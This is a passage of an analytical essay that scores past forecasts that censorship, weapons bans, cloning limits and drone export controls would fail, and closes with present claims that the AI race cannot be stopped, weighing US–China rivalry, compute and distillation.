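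This method misses posts that an automatic filter stopped before they appeared, and posts that people were too frightened to write. The data also predate Xi Jinping's leadership, which brought tighter rules. *Dilemma of criticism* contrasts the collective-action explanation of the censors' aims with studies finding that the party bans news that directly threatens its legitimacy, even when no protest is expected. Both explanations could be right, since the censors may treat news reports and ordinary users' posts differently, and under either one they leave most conversation alone.

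Clinton's mechanism also depended on people wanting the forbidden information once they could reach it. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2019) tested this in an 18-month experiment with university students in Beijing between 2015 and 2017. A randomly chosen group received free uncensored internet access, while the others kept the usual censored internet. Quartz's *Access to the uncensored media changes Chinese views* puts the total at 1,800 students, two-thirds of them in the group given access, while SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a Stanford summary, puts it at 1,400.

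Free access alone made almost no difference to what the students read. Nearly half of those who received it never used it, and hardly any of the rest spent time on blocked foreign news sites. For a few months, Chen and Yang also gave some students small rewards for answering quizzes about foreign news reports. These students began to read foreign news and kept reading it after the rewards stopped.

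The American Economic Association (2019) reports that reading the news made the students more pessimistic about the Chinese economy and more sceptical of the government, and that more of them planned to leave the country. According to Lantern's summary, access with encouragement moved the median student from the 47th to the 56th percentile across the outcomes measured. But the students passed on little of what they had learned. Chen and Yang calculate from this that Chinese censorship could survive even if many people gained uncensored access.

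These students lived in the capital and were presumably more curious about foreign news than most Chinese people, so demand elsewhere may be even lower. But encouragement raised their demand. Some of the low demand must itself come from censorship, since people who have never read a newspaper cannot easily judge whether it is worth the trouble. A government that relies on making access inconvenient is therefore vulnerable to anything that suddenly gives many people a reason to seek out blocked news.

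### Where the forecasts did better

File sharing is the strongest example in favor of the forecasts, because millions of people wanted the material and copying it was cheap. Napster, launched in 1999, let people copy songs from each other's computers but kept a central index of who had what. American courts could therefore stop the service by acting against one company, and it closed in July 2001. Later systems worked without a central index. Courts ruled against several of the companies behind them, but the programs kept circulating. The American record industry took legal action against about 35,000 people between 2003 and 2008, but file sharing continued.

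American revenue from recorded music fell from about $14.6 billion in 1999 to about $7 billion in 2014, although economists dispute how much of the decline was due to piracy. The industry recovered after cheap streaming gave most listeners less reason to copy music illegally.

Making content harder to reach had some effect even on online piracy. Brett Danaher and colleagues studied British court orders that made internet providers block pirate video sites. When a court blocked only The Pirate Bay in 2012, its users mostly moved to other pirate sites. Blocking 19 sites in 2013 and 53 in 2014 worked better, and affected users increased their visits to legal streaming services by roughly a tenth. Blocking many sites at once left fewer easy alternatives, which made piracy inconvenient enough that some people paid instead.

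Leaked documents are even harder to suppress, because one surviving copy is enough to keep them available. OpenNet Initiative's *WikiLeaks* (August 2010) called Gilmore's line one of the net's "sacred texts". That November, the WikiLeaks site began publishing about 250,000 American diplomatic cables. Amazon stopped hosting the site, another company withdrew the site's web address, and card companies stopped processing donations to it. Supporters put up more than a thousand copies of the site within about a week, and the cables are still online.

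This fits Gilmore's later, broader version of the forecast, in which the net includes the people who copy threatened material as well as the wires and machines. The pressure still did damage. WikiLeaks said it had lost 95 percent of its revenue, and Chelsea Manning, who had leaked the cables, spent seven years in custody.

People also get past blocks in large numbers when a government suddenly takes away something they use every day. In September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong, China blocked Instagram. William Hobbs and Roberts found in a 2018 study that the block led millions of Chinese users to get virtual private networks (VPNs), services that can carry traffic past local censorship. Many then joined Twitter and Facebook, which China had blocked years before. Those older blocks had not recently caused a similar rush to VPNs, because people had grown used to them.

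Russia's first attempt to block the messaging service Telegram, in 2018, also failed. The regulator blocked millions of cloud companies' internet addresses, which disrupted unrelated websites but left Telegram available. Russia lifted the ban in 2020. By then a 2019 law required access providers to install filtering equipment that the regulator could control directly, so the earlier failure did not show whether a later attempt would work.

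### Shutdowns in Iran and Russia

Freedom House, an American group that campaigns for democracy, scores countries each year on how free their internet is. Its latest report, *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026), covers June 2025 to May 2026 and finds a sixteenth consecutive year of decline. Conditions worsened in 16 of the 38 countries assessed and improved in eight. The previous edition, *An Uncertain Future for the Global Internet* (Freedom House, 2025), covered 72 countries, of which 27 got worse and 17 got better. The smaller sample in the latest edition makes the two hard to compare, but the share of countries getting worse was similar, at 38 percent in the previous edition and 42 percent in the latest.

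Prothom Alo's *ইন্টারনেট স্বাধীনতায় বাংলাদেশের উন্নতি, গণমাধ্যম নিয়ে উদ্বেগ* (2026) lists internet freedom scores on a scale from 0 to 100, with Estonia at the top with 91, Russia at 16, and China, Iran and Myanmar at the bottom with 9 each. About 31 percent of the world's internet users live in countries rated "not free", another 31 percent in countries rated "partly free", and only 9 percent in countries rated "free". The rest live in countries that were not assessed. The scores reflect surveillance and punishment for what people write, as well as whether users can reach a page.

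Iran went furthest. In January 2026, its government responded to nationwide protests with mass killings and a near-total, 20-day internet shutdown. After the United States and Israel attacked in February, the government cut most people off the internet for about 88 days, the longest national shutdown Freedom House has recorded. Some Iranians used Starlink satellite terminals, which do not depend on Iranian internet providers. The authorities jammed the signals, and a man accused of having a terminal died after a violent arrest.

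A full shutdown leaves most people with no way around it, but it also cuts off the businesses and officials that a government needs. This drawback was Clinton's best argument, since he expected a modern economy to force China to accept an open internet. By May, Iranian companies were selling some customers access to the global internet at five times the normal price if they consented to surveillance. Vesteinsson calls this a two-tier system. If it lasts, the government can give its elites the connections they need while keeping most people offline.

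Russia is trying to make shutdowns less disruptive in a different way. It blocked Facebook and Instagram in March 2022 and restricted calls on WhatsApp and Telegram in August 2025, while promoting a state-backed messenger called Max. In September 2025 the authorities introduced a register of approved services, including Max and state media, that internet providers should keep running when they cut off everything else. A February 2026 law lets the security service order shutdowns once the president has issued a decree.

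Moscow had a 19-day shutdown of mobile internet in March 2026, and that month the authorities reportedly told internet access providers to bar VPN users. During another shutdown in May, people reported that even approved websites did not work, so the system of approved sites is still unreliable. A determined minority can probably still reach blocked content, but doing so is getting harder and riskier.

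Other governments are building similar chokepoints. In July 2025 Kyrgyzstan ordered all access providers to send their international traffic through one state-owned company. Gilmore's independent feeds depended on many separate connections to the outside world, and a government can reduce the number of those connections by decree.

An internet shutdown may not save a government. Sheikh Hasina's government in Bangladesh cut the internet during the 2024 uprising and fell anyway that August. The country then went a full year without a shutdown for the first time since 2016, and its score rose from 40 to 50 in two years. The score improved because the government changed, not because people found new ways around the controls.

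### Age limits in democracies

The American law that provoked Barlow's manifesto was meant to protect children. In 1997 the Supreme Court struck down the law's main restrictions on indecent material, relying on the constitutional protection that Barlow had thought might become unnecessary. In June 2025 the Court upheld a Texas law requiring websites with sexual material to check visitors' ages.

Age limits on social media go further. Australia's ban on accounts for children under 16, the first of its kind, took effect in December 2025 and applies to ten large platforms, including Instagram, Snapchat and TikTok. By March 2026 platforms had removed around 5 million accounts. Indonesia introduced an under-16 ban that month, and by June its officials had reported 4.7 million deleted accounts. Nineteen American states had passed similar laws by then, but lawsuits had put most of them on hold.

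The number of deleted accounts is a poor measure of how many children stopped using social media. In one early Australian study cited by Vesteinsson, 85 percent of the under-16s surveyed still used it after the ban. In another, more than 60 percent of 14- and 15-year-olds still used it, and 57 percent of those said they had manipulated the age checks. These are early surveys, and someone who looks at one video a week counts as still using social media, so the ban may have reduced the time children spend on it.

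The Beijing students mostly ignored foreign news even when they had free access to it, while Australian teenagers mostly got past a legal barrier to use banned platforms. Demand explains much of the difference, because the teenagers' friends were on those platforms. The penalties also matter, since the Australian law puts duties on companies and does not punish children. A small obstacle can therefore keep most people from reading a foreign newspaper but fail to keep them off a service they use every day.

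### Verdicts for most users and for the determined

None of these forecasts said how many people had to get past the censors for censorship to have failed, so each needs two verdicts:

| Forecast | Most users | A determined minority |
|---|---|---|
| Gilmore, 1993: the net routes around censorship | Came true for Usenet, failed for the internet as a whole | Came true in part: leaks and pirated music survive, but most people cannot get around a full shutdown |
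| Barlow, 1996: guard posts will work only briefly | Failed | Came true in part: many get past them, at some cost and risk |
| Clinton, 2000: China cannot control the internet | Failed | Came true in part: VPN users can reach blocked sites, but the state can arrest them |

Whether Gilmore was right depends on whether his line covers only the software he was describing or the whole internet, as people came to read it. Barlow's forecast is less open to interpretation. *It's Been 20 Years Since This Man Declared Cyberspace Independence* (Greenberg, 2016) reports that he still stood by his Declaration in 2016, but the Declaration's "a small time" can hardly mean the thirty years that have now passed.

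Clinton's forecast failed even though internet use in China grew as he predicted. China had about 1.1 billion internet users by the end of 2024, more than fifty times the 20 million he expected in 2000, and most of them had cheap phones. The government hired censors, made companies responsible for what their users wrote and kept control of internet connections to other countries while the economy grew.

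## Chemical and biological weapons, human cloning and armed drones

Nerve agents, cloned embryos and armed aircraft take money and skill to produce, unlike the information in the internet forecasts, which anyone can copy at almost no cost. Forecasters expected both requirements to fall until use became widespread, an assumption similar to the one behind Kennedy's figures for the bomb. Their forecasts were least accurate for human cloning and most accurate for armed drones.

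### Gas attacks on cities

Poison gas killed about 90,000 soldiers in the First World War, and many people expected aircraft to drop it on cities in the next one. In November 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former and future British prime minister, told the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through". He doubted that any ban on a weapon would survive a war, and said governments were preparing for gas bombing even though the Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited it. The protocol banned the use of chemical and biological weapons but let countries make and store them, and many governments joined only after reserving the right to use them in retaliation. By the Munich crisis of September 1938, Britain had some 38 million gas masks ready for its population.

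Bombers did get through, and they killed hundreds of thousands of civilians with explosives and fire. But no air force dropped gas on a European city in the Second World War, although Germany had nerve agents that the Allies lacked. Moral objections can't explain why Germany held back, since the same government murdered millions of people in gas chambers.

Fear of retaliation explains it better. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36 and Japan used gas in China, both against enemies who could not respond in kind. German leaders wrongly assumed that the Allies had nerve agents too. In July 1944 Winston Churchill asked his military chiefs to consider drenching German cities with gas. They advised against it, partly because Germany would do the same to British cities. The forecast of gas attacks on cities failed, but Baldwin's low opinion of the treaty may have been right.

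### The "poor man's atomic bomb"

The next forecast was about these weapons spreading to poorer countries. Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran for much of their war in the 1980s, and in March 1988 it killed thousands of Kurdish civilians with them in the town of Halabja. That October the speaker of Iran's parliament, Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, called chemical and biological weapons the poor man's atomic bomb and said they were easy to produce. A few months later CIA director William Webster told Congress that as many as 20 countries might be developing chemical weapons.

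The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and came into force in 1997. It bans possession as well as use, and requires members to declare and destroy their stocks. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit both military sites and civilian chemical plants. Every country except Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan has joined, and only eight members ever declared a stockpile. The United States was the last of these to finish destroying its stockpile, eliminating its final declared munition at a plant in Kentucky on 7 July 2023. The OPCW (2023) confirmed that day that members had irreversibly destroyed all declared stockpiles.

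That success covers only declared stockpiles. The Journal, an Irish news site, noted at the time that some states probably kept secret reserves. Syria joined the convention in 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in the Damascus suburb of Ghouta, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International investigators later found that its air force had used sarin in 2017 and chlorine in 2018. Russia reported in 2017 that it had destroyed its entire stockpile, but the following year a Russian nerve agent poisoned a former spy, Sergei Skripal, in the English city of Salisbury. In July 2023 the OPCW's director-general said that the use and threatened use of chemical weapons would remain a priority for his organisation.

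Armed groups have also used chemical weapons. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed 13 people. It had hoped to kill many more, and it had trained chemists, its own laboratories and far more money than most such groups. Islamic State fighters used mustard gas in Iraq and Syria in 2015 and 2016, but killed few people with it compared with the number they killed with bombs and guns.

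A middling state, and sometimes a rich cult, could afford and make chemical weapons, but few wanted them. Soldiers with masks and suits can survive gas, so it works best against people who have none. Chemical weapons also do not deter attack as nuclear weapons do. The coalition that fought Iraq in 1991 attacked despite Iraq's large chemical stocks. Governments lost little by giving these weapons up, which made the treaty much easier to agree. The forecast that cheap chemical weapons would spread widely was wrong, although some governments went on using them.

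### The Soviet biological programme

Countries banned biological weapons earlier, in the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. The United States had ended its offensive programme in 1969. Unlike the later chemical treaty, the convention has no inspectors.

The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three official sponsors and broke it from the start. In the early 1970s it set up a network of supposedly civilian institutes, known as Biopreparat, to hide an expansion of its weapons work. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the truth but had little idea of the programme's size until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one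 of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

For about fifteen years, then, anyone who counted only the programmes governments admitted to would have thought the ban was working far better than it was. Biological programmes are harder to detect than nuclear ones because they can look like vaccine research, while a nuclear programme needs large plants and usually a test, which satellites and seismometers can detect. The low number of known biological programmes is therefore weaker evidence of restraint than the low number of nuclear states. In its yearly compliance reports since 2021, the US State Department has said that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programmes.

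The Soviet case is evidence of cheating by a country that already had the weapon. It does not show that the technology spread secretly to many new holders, and a programme that employed tens of thousands of people is a poor example of falling costs. But it does show that a country can sign a ban and then break it, so forecasts about whether countries will sign and whether they will comply need separate evidence.

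### An attack by the end of 2013

In late 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI later concluded that the sender was an experienced scientist at an army laboratory, so the attack did not show that novices could do the same. It still made biological terrorism a leading fear in Washington, and Congress set up a commission on the subject, led by former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent.

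In December 2008, the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism judged in *World at Risk* that terrorists would "more likely than not" use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013, unless the world acted "decisively and with great urgency". It thought terrorists were more likely to obtain and use a biological weapon than a nuclear one.

This forecast is unusually well suited to scoring because it has an event, a deadline and a rough probability. It was controversial at once, and according to the Arms Control Association, one of the commission's own members, Henry Sokolski, criticised it. Retellings also tended to drop the condition. In Kelemen (2008), a radio report, Graham leaves out both the condition and the terrorists, saying only that a weapon of mass destruction will more likely than not be used "someplace in the world" before the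 end of 2013. Graham Allison, a Harvard scholar and commission member, was more careful before Congress, and the Belfer Center's *Testimony to the House Armed Services Committee* gives the whole sentence, including the condition.

The Syrian government's sarin attack in August 2013 makes Graham's radio version of the forecast true, but it does not satisfy the written version, which was about terrorists.

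No terrorist used a nuclear weapon by the deadline, and none caused mass deaths with a biological one. The nearest events were two small attacks in April 2013. A man in Mississippi posted letters containing the poison ricin to President Obama and a senator, but they harmed nobody. Two brothers killed three people at the Boston Marathon with pressure-cooker bombs. Prosecutors charged the surviving brother with using a weapon of mass destruction because American law defines the term to include ordinary bombs, but the commission's 2008 warning was not about bombs of that kind.

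The forecast applied only if decisive action was not taken, but that condition does not excuse its failure either. Kelemen quotes Talent as telling a news conference that the commission was trying to make policymakers and the public more aware of the danger, so the commission presumably hoped the forecast would prompt action that kept it from coming true. But in January 2010 the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism (2010) repeated the forecast to the president. It also graded the government's work since the first report and gave an F for readiness to respond to a biological attack, so by its own account decisive action had not been taken.

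The written forecast therefore failed, though not by much. If "more likely than not" means 55 percent, its Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.30, against 0.25 for a coin toss. One miss at those odds is weak evidence about the forecasters' judgment, but the years since provide stronger evidence. An even chance over five years implies a yearly risk of about 13 percent. At that rate, the chance of reaching late 2026 without a terrorist attack of the kind the commission feared would have been about 8 percent. Either the world was lucky, the danger fell after 2008 as governments weakened al-Qaeda, or the estimate was too high from the beginning.

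### A wager on a million casualties

In 2017 the psychologist Steven Pinker accepted a bet from Martin Rees, the British Astronomer Royal, on Long Bets, a website that records public predictions. According to UnHerd, a British online magazine, the stake was $400, and Rees predicted that "bioterror or bioerror" would lead to a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period starting no later than 31 December 2020.

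The terms were more exact than those of most famous forecasts. In a blog post by the musician Bob Ostertag, Rees defines bioerror as an accident with the same effect as a terror attack. Casualties would include people who needed hospital treatment but exclude indirect deaths, and the official number would be the highest count from any of three named health bodies.

COVID-19 easily met the numerical test, since the World Health Organization recorded more than a million deaths from it in the second half of 2020 alone. Rees won if the virus escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, which would make it a bioerror, and Pinker won if it passed to people from an animal at a market or a farm.

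Neither man had written down what should happen if nobody could tell who had won. The science writer Matt Ridley predicted that Rees would probably have to pay, and that this would be the wrong result. In a June 2021 article, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, Rees still treated the wager as open. The evidence since then has not settled the matter. In January 2025 the CIA said that a laboratory origin was more likely, but with low confidence. That June, an expert group advising the World Health Organization found that the available evidence favoured an animal source, and complained that China had withheld the data needed to rule out a laboratory accident.

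The bet cannot be judged yet and may never be. It is also only partly about the spread of technology. A laboratory leak would show that trained researchers can make catastrophic mistakes, whereas the commission had feared that people who wanted to kill would get the means to do so.

### Cloned babies

In February 1997 scientists at the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from a cell of an adult ewe. They had replaced the nucleus of an egg with that of the ewe's cell. Many people assumed that somebody would soon do the same with a human egg, and Live Science's *Why haven't we cloned a human yet?* recalls speculation that the first human clone was only a few years away.

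Scientific American's *I, Clone*, written around 1999, made the unusually specific forecast that a team would probably announce the first cloned baby within the first five years of the new century, and that within a few more years the child would be one of hundreds or thousands. MIT Technology Review's *Dolly at 10* (2007) suggested that news of a real cloned baby might come within another ten years. In *First cloned baby born* (2008), the stem-cell biologist Miodrag Stojkovic thought it could happen "any day" because some countries had no rules against it.

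Several people said they were cloning humans. STAT's *Cloning humans is technically possible. It's curious no one has tried* (2020) lists the physicist Richard Seed, who seems to have done nothing, and two fertility doctors, Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos, who claimed pregnancies but never announced a birth. Clonaid, a company founded by a religious group that believes aliens created humanity, claimed in December 2002 that a cloned girl had been born, but it never let anyone test her. Nobody has verified a human clone in the nearly thirty years since Dolly.

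Laws only partly explain why human reproductive cloning has not spread. In *‘A real mystery’*, the law professor Henry Greely (2020) points out that many countries have never banned it, and that researchers showed in 2013 that they could clone human embryos. He finds it curious that nobody has even announced a new attempt.

The danger to the child is probably the largest obstacle to human cloning. The Roslin team made 277 reconstructed eggs to produce Dolly. Medical Xpress (2016) reports that only a handful of cloned animal embryos survive to birth and that many of the survivors later have health problems. When Chinese scientists cloned two monkeys in 2018, they had to put 79 embryos into 21 surrogate mothers. A farmer or a laboratory can accept such losses, but few doctors or mothers would. Scientific American's *Cloning of a Human* adds that the process has proved much harder in humans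 than in other mammals.

Stojkovic said that a human clone could come any day, but in the same passage he named two further obstacles, the difficulty of getting human eggs and the lack of any medical need for a clone. Infertile couples can already have children with donated eggs or sperm. Cloning did become a business for dead pets and prize horses, where customers want a copy and the law allows it.

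The two forecasts with dates, for 2005 and roughly 2017, failed. Despite its title, MIT Technology Review's *Cloning Can't Be Stopped* claimed only that people would come to accept human cloning if doctors made it medically safe, as they had come to accept surrogate motherhood. Nobody has made it safe, so that forecast cannot be judged.

### Gene-edited children

The editing of human embryos supports doubts about scientists' self-restraint better than cloning does. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls when they were embryos, to make them resistant to HIV. Scientific bodies had already said that it was far too early to try this. A third child from the same project was born in 2019, and in December of that year a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison.

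Editing an embryo is much easier than cloning one. CRISPR, a tool researchers introduced in 2012, had made gene editing cheap enough for thousands of laboratories, and He Jiankui could add it to ordinary fertility treatment. One scientist with some money and a few helpers could therefore edit embryos, much as forecasters had imagined someone would clone them. Despite this wide access, no further births of edited children came to light in the next seven years. About 75 countries prohibit using an edited embryo to start a pregnancy.

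That may change. In 2025 at least three American start-ups, Manhattan Genomics, Preventive and Bootstrap Bio, said they wanted to offer embryo editing to parents who could otherwise pass on a disease. Preventive announced that October that it had raised about $30 million. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that its backers included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and that the company had looked at working in the United Arab Emirates. Since 2015 Congress has barred American regulators from considering a trial. Preventive said it would do years of laboratory research first and would not proceed if the method proved unsafe.

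The start-ups make embryo editing more likely to spread because they expect to sell it, which no one ever expected to do with cloned babies. Demand could still be small, since most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have doctors test their embryos and choose an unaffected one. It is too early to judge a forecast that edited children will become common.

### Armed drones and the missile rules

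The United States first used an armed drone in November 2001, when a Predator fired a missile in Afghanistan. For about ten years afterward, hardly anyone else had one. The main formal barrier was the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a voluntary arrangement that seven countries announced in April 1987 to slow the spread of missiles able to carry nuclear weapons. It now has 35 members.

The arrangement covers any missile or unmanned aircraft that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Members agree to a "strong presumption" against exporting such systems. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* cites Richard Speier, who worked on the negotiations, on how these limits were chosen. American officials estimated that the lightest bomb a new nuclear state was likely to build would weigh 450 to 1,000 kilograms. They based the 300-kilometre range on distances in Korea, the smallest region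 where they expected such missiles to matter. The rules included drones because people in 1987 expected them to be one more way of delivering such weapons, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Uncrewed military systems*.

Experts disagreed about whether the rules would hold. Around 2014 the political scientist Sarah Kreps argued in *Preventing the Proliferation of Armed Drones* that the spread was not inevitable. An advanced armed drone needs satellite links, ground stations and engineers who can make them work together, and most states lacked these. France and Italy had failed to build their own drones and bought unarmed American ones. A Russian prototype had burned on take-off in 2010, which she took as further evidence that Russia was decades behind. She wanted a new agreement that would also include China, Israel and Iran, but admitted that their interests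 made this difficult.

*Drone Proliferation* (2017), a report from the Washington research institute CNAS, stated that "further drone proliferation is inevitable". It counted at least 16 countries with armed drones and 20 more trying to develop them. Michael Horowitz (2017), one of its authors, wrote separately that armed drones could become as common as fighter aircraft or tanks within a generation. Like Kennedy and Clinton, these forecasters were arguing for a policy. They wanted the United States to sell more drones to its allies, and their case was stronger if drones would spread even without those sales.

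### Forty-eight states and hundreds of groups

The forecast that armed drones would spread has done well so far. Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann found in *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* that only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones before 2011, and that 18 more countries obtained them by 2019. Eleven of the 18 bought from China. The latest full count is in *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025), by the British campaign group Drone Wars UK. It covers only larger, reusable aircraft of the Predator type, so the figures below are not perfectly comparable.

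| Date | States with armed drones | Count by |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2011 | 3 | Horowitz and colleagues |
| June 2017 | About 17 | Horowitz |
| End of 2019 | 21 | Horowitz and colleagues |
| March 2025 | 48 | Drone Wars UK |

Turkey took over from China as the main supplier. Of the 48 states, 23 got their first armed drones from Turkey, all since the start of 2021. Shafaq News' *US and Iran account for 86% of military drone exports*, which uses SIPRI data, reports that Turkey sold drones to 28 countries between 2022 and 2025 and supplied 281 of the 486 large reusable ones exported worldwide. Iran exported about 6,800 drones in those years, nearly all of them Shahed-136s, which fly into their target and explode. These exports added little to the number of countries that have drones, because 99 percent went to Russia for use in one war.

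Some of the 48 countries have less drone capability than the count suggests. Drone Wars UK's *States operating armed MALE drones* (2025) reports that in 2019 only one of Iraq's Chinese drones was working, that Jordan disliked its own and put them up for sale, and that Kazakhstan seems to have bought two for prestige. Indonesia spent at least seven years trying to develop an armed drone and cancelled it in 2022. Kreps was right that these aircraft are hard to build and run, but countries can buy them instead of building them, so her evidence was a poor guide to how many would have them. Her view of Russia was also soon out of date, since Horowitz listed Russia in 2017 among six countries that had built armed drones.

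Armed groups have adopted drones faster than states, using much simpler machines. Vision of Humanity's *How drones have shaped the nature of conflict* counts six non-state groups that made a drone attack in 2018 and 91 in 2023. *What's driving conflict today?* (2025), from the conflict monitor ACLED, finds 469 groups that had made one in the previous five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025. Security Management's *Global Peacefulness is Deteriorating* (2026) puts the number of groups using drones at about 565, though some may use them only for scouting. It also reports that drone strikes rose from 364 in 2018 to more than 42,000 in 2025. Ukraine and Russia account for about 87 percent of the 2025 strikes, which leaves more than 5,000 elsewhere, about fourteen times the 2018 world total.

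### Why the export limits failed

The missile rules limited payload weight, which was the wrong measure for armed drones. The limit was based on a crude nuclear bomb, so it hardly restricts a drone whose missiles weigh about 50 kilograms each. Horowitz points out that China advertised its export models with payloads just under the 500-kilogram limit, and that an Israeli firm offered India a version of its Heron with a payload of 450 kilograms, though nobody can check such claims. Kreps had anticipated such designs, because an American company had already designed a lighter Predator for the United Arab Emirates.

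The countries selling armed drones also had little reason to hold back. China, Israel and Iran are not members of the Missile Technology Control Regime. Turkey is a member, but its best-selling drone, the Bayraktar TB2, carries only about 150 kilograms, well below the regime's payload limit. Turkey has since exported the much larger Akinci, which exceeds the limit by its maker's own figures. Other members can't stop those sales because each government decides on its own exports.

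Withholding parts was a possible way to limit the spread of armed drones, but a weak one. The TB2 relied on a Canadian camera system to find its targets. Canada stopped the sales in October 2020, after Azerbaijan used the drones against Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh. Turkey switched to a Turkish-made camera and kept exporting the drones. Groups that adapt consumer drones are even harder to cut off. *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo, 2026), a United Nations study of Myanmar, attributes the rapid spread there to commercial parts, freely available knowledge and improvised workshops. Myanmar's rebels learned largely from instructions on the internet and ordered parts from China. People had wrongly predicted that gas and cloning would spread in the same way.

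Demand was strong as well. Azerbaijan's victory in 2020 was powerful publicity for armed drones, and governments fighting insurgents wanted to strike without risking pilots. Armed drones also don't carry the stigma that gas does. No treaty bans them, and after years of using them fairly openly, the United States was in a weak position to tell others not to.

CSIS goes further and argues that American refusals to sell armed drones made the spread worse by creating business for rivals in Turkey, South Korea, Israel and China. This is plausible for Turkey, which tried for years to buy armed American drones before it built its own. It is less convincing for China, which had reason to build drones for its own army anyway. Only three countries had armed drones in the decade after 2001. The limits may have delayed the spread, but the difficulty of building armed drones could explain the low number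 equally well.

The United States government has now largely accepted the argument for selling. In September 2025 the State Department said that it would review exports of many large drones as it does those of fighter aircraft. The forecast may therefore have helped to fulfil itself, but so far only slightly. Drone Wars UK lists just five states as newly or already armed with American drones: Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain. The spread since 2017 came mainly from Turkey, whose decision to sell did not depend on an American forecast.

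The prediction that export limits would not hold came true. Horowitz's stronger forecast was that armed drones could become as widespread as tanks by about the 2040s. Well over a hundred countries have tanks, and on the 2025 count, fewer than half as many had the larger drones.

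## Present claims that the AI race cannot be stopped

Within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, people were telling the US Congress that nobody could stop AI. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach found that industry witnesses often treated the advance of AI as unavoidable, and that senators took up the idea.

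At the first hearing, in May 2023, Senator Cory Booker said there was "no way to put this genie in the bottle". William Dally, chief scientist of the chip designer Nvidia, used the same image that September. He said that anyone could look up AI algorithms and send AI software anywhere in the world. Some experts had asked for a pause in AI development. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush with few law enforcers.

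Dally was describing software that already existed, while Blumenthal was predicting that nobody would choose to stop. As a senator, Blumenthal could have tried to stop the AI race himself. Leach sees a contradiction in the industry's testimony, because witnesses called AI inevitable but also warned that heavy regulation would hold it back. Both claims could be true if regulation slowed only American companies.

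Leach is a critic of the industry, and she quotes typical statements rather than counting how often the idea came up. She also gives the number of witnesses as 21 in one place and 16 in another. The paper is good evidence that lawmakers had heard the claim, but not of how many believed it.

Later statements put more weight on rivalry between countries. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang wrote that governments' pursuit of military dominance was feeding a bitter race, and that voluntary industry pauses "cannot change this reality". In September 2026 President Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). He also warned that tighter safety rules could give China an edge, according to Open Magazine's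 *AI's Brake War*. On 26 September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). His refusal to slow down makes the forecast that the race cannot be stopped more likely to come true, though it was not itself a forecast.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), while also asking for a slowdown. His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely.

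These statements rely on four mechanisms:

- Rivals will not stop, so no one can.
- Knowledge and model files copy freely.
- The cost of a given capability keeps falling.
- Commercial and military demand is too strong.

Rivalry and demand give the leaders reasons to keep racing, and free copying and falling costs help AI spread to new holders.

### Would China keep going?

Strauss and Truman made the argument about rivals in the case of the hydrogen bomb, and they correctly forecast that the Soviets would not hold back. With AI, the rival people usually mean is China.

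The narrow American lead is good evidence for the argument that the AI race cannot be stopped. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The United States could lose its lead if it paused for a year or two while China kept going at full speed.

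But Chinese companies might slow down too, because part of their progress comes from American work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the Chinese lag at about seven months, based on an average from the research group Epoch AI, and adds about two months to account for American models that have not yet been released. The top American companies have roughly 16 times as much computing power as the top Chinese ones, which by itself should put them about 13 months ahead. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that Chinese companies make up about half of that lead through distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

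If American companies held back their new models, Chinese companies would have less to distil. American companies could also give up some computing power and stay ahead. A 16-fold computing advantage is four doublings, so if the American lead grows with the logarithm of that advantage, halving American computing power would shorten the 13-month lead by about a quarter.

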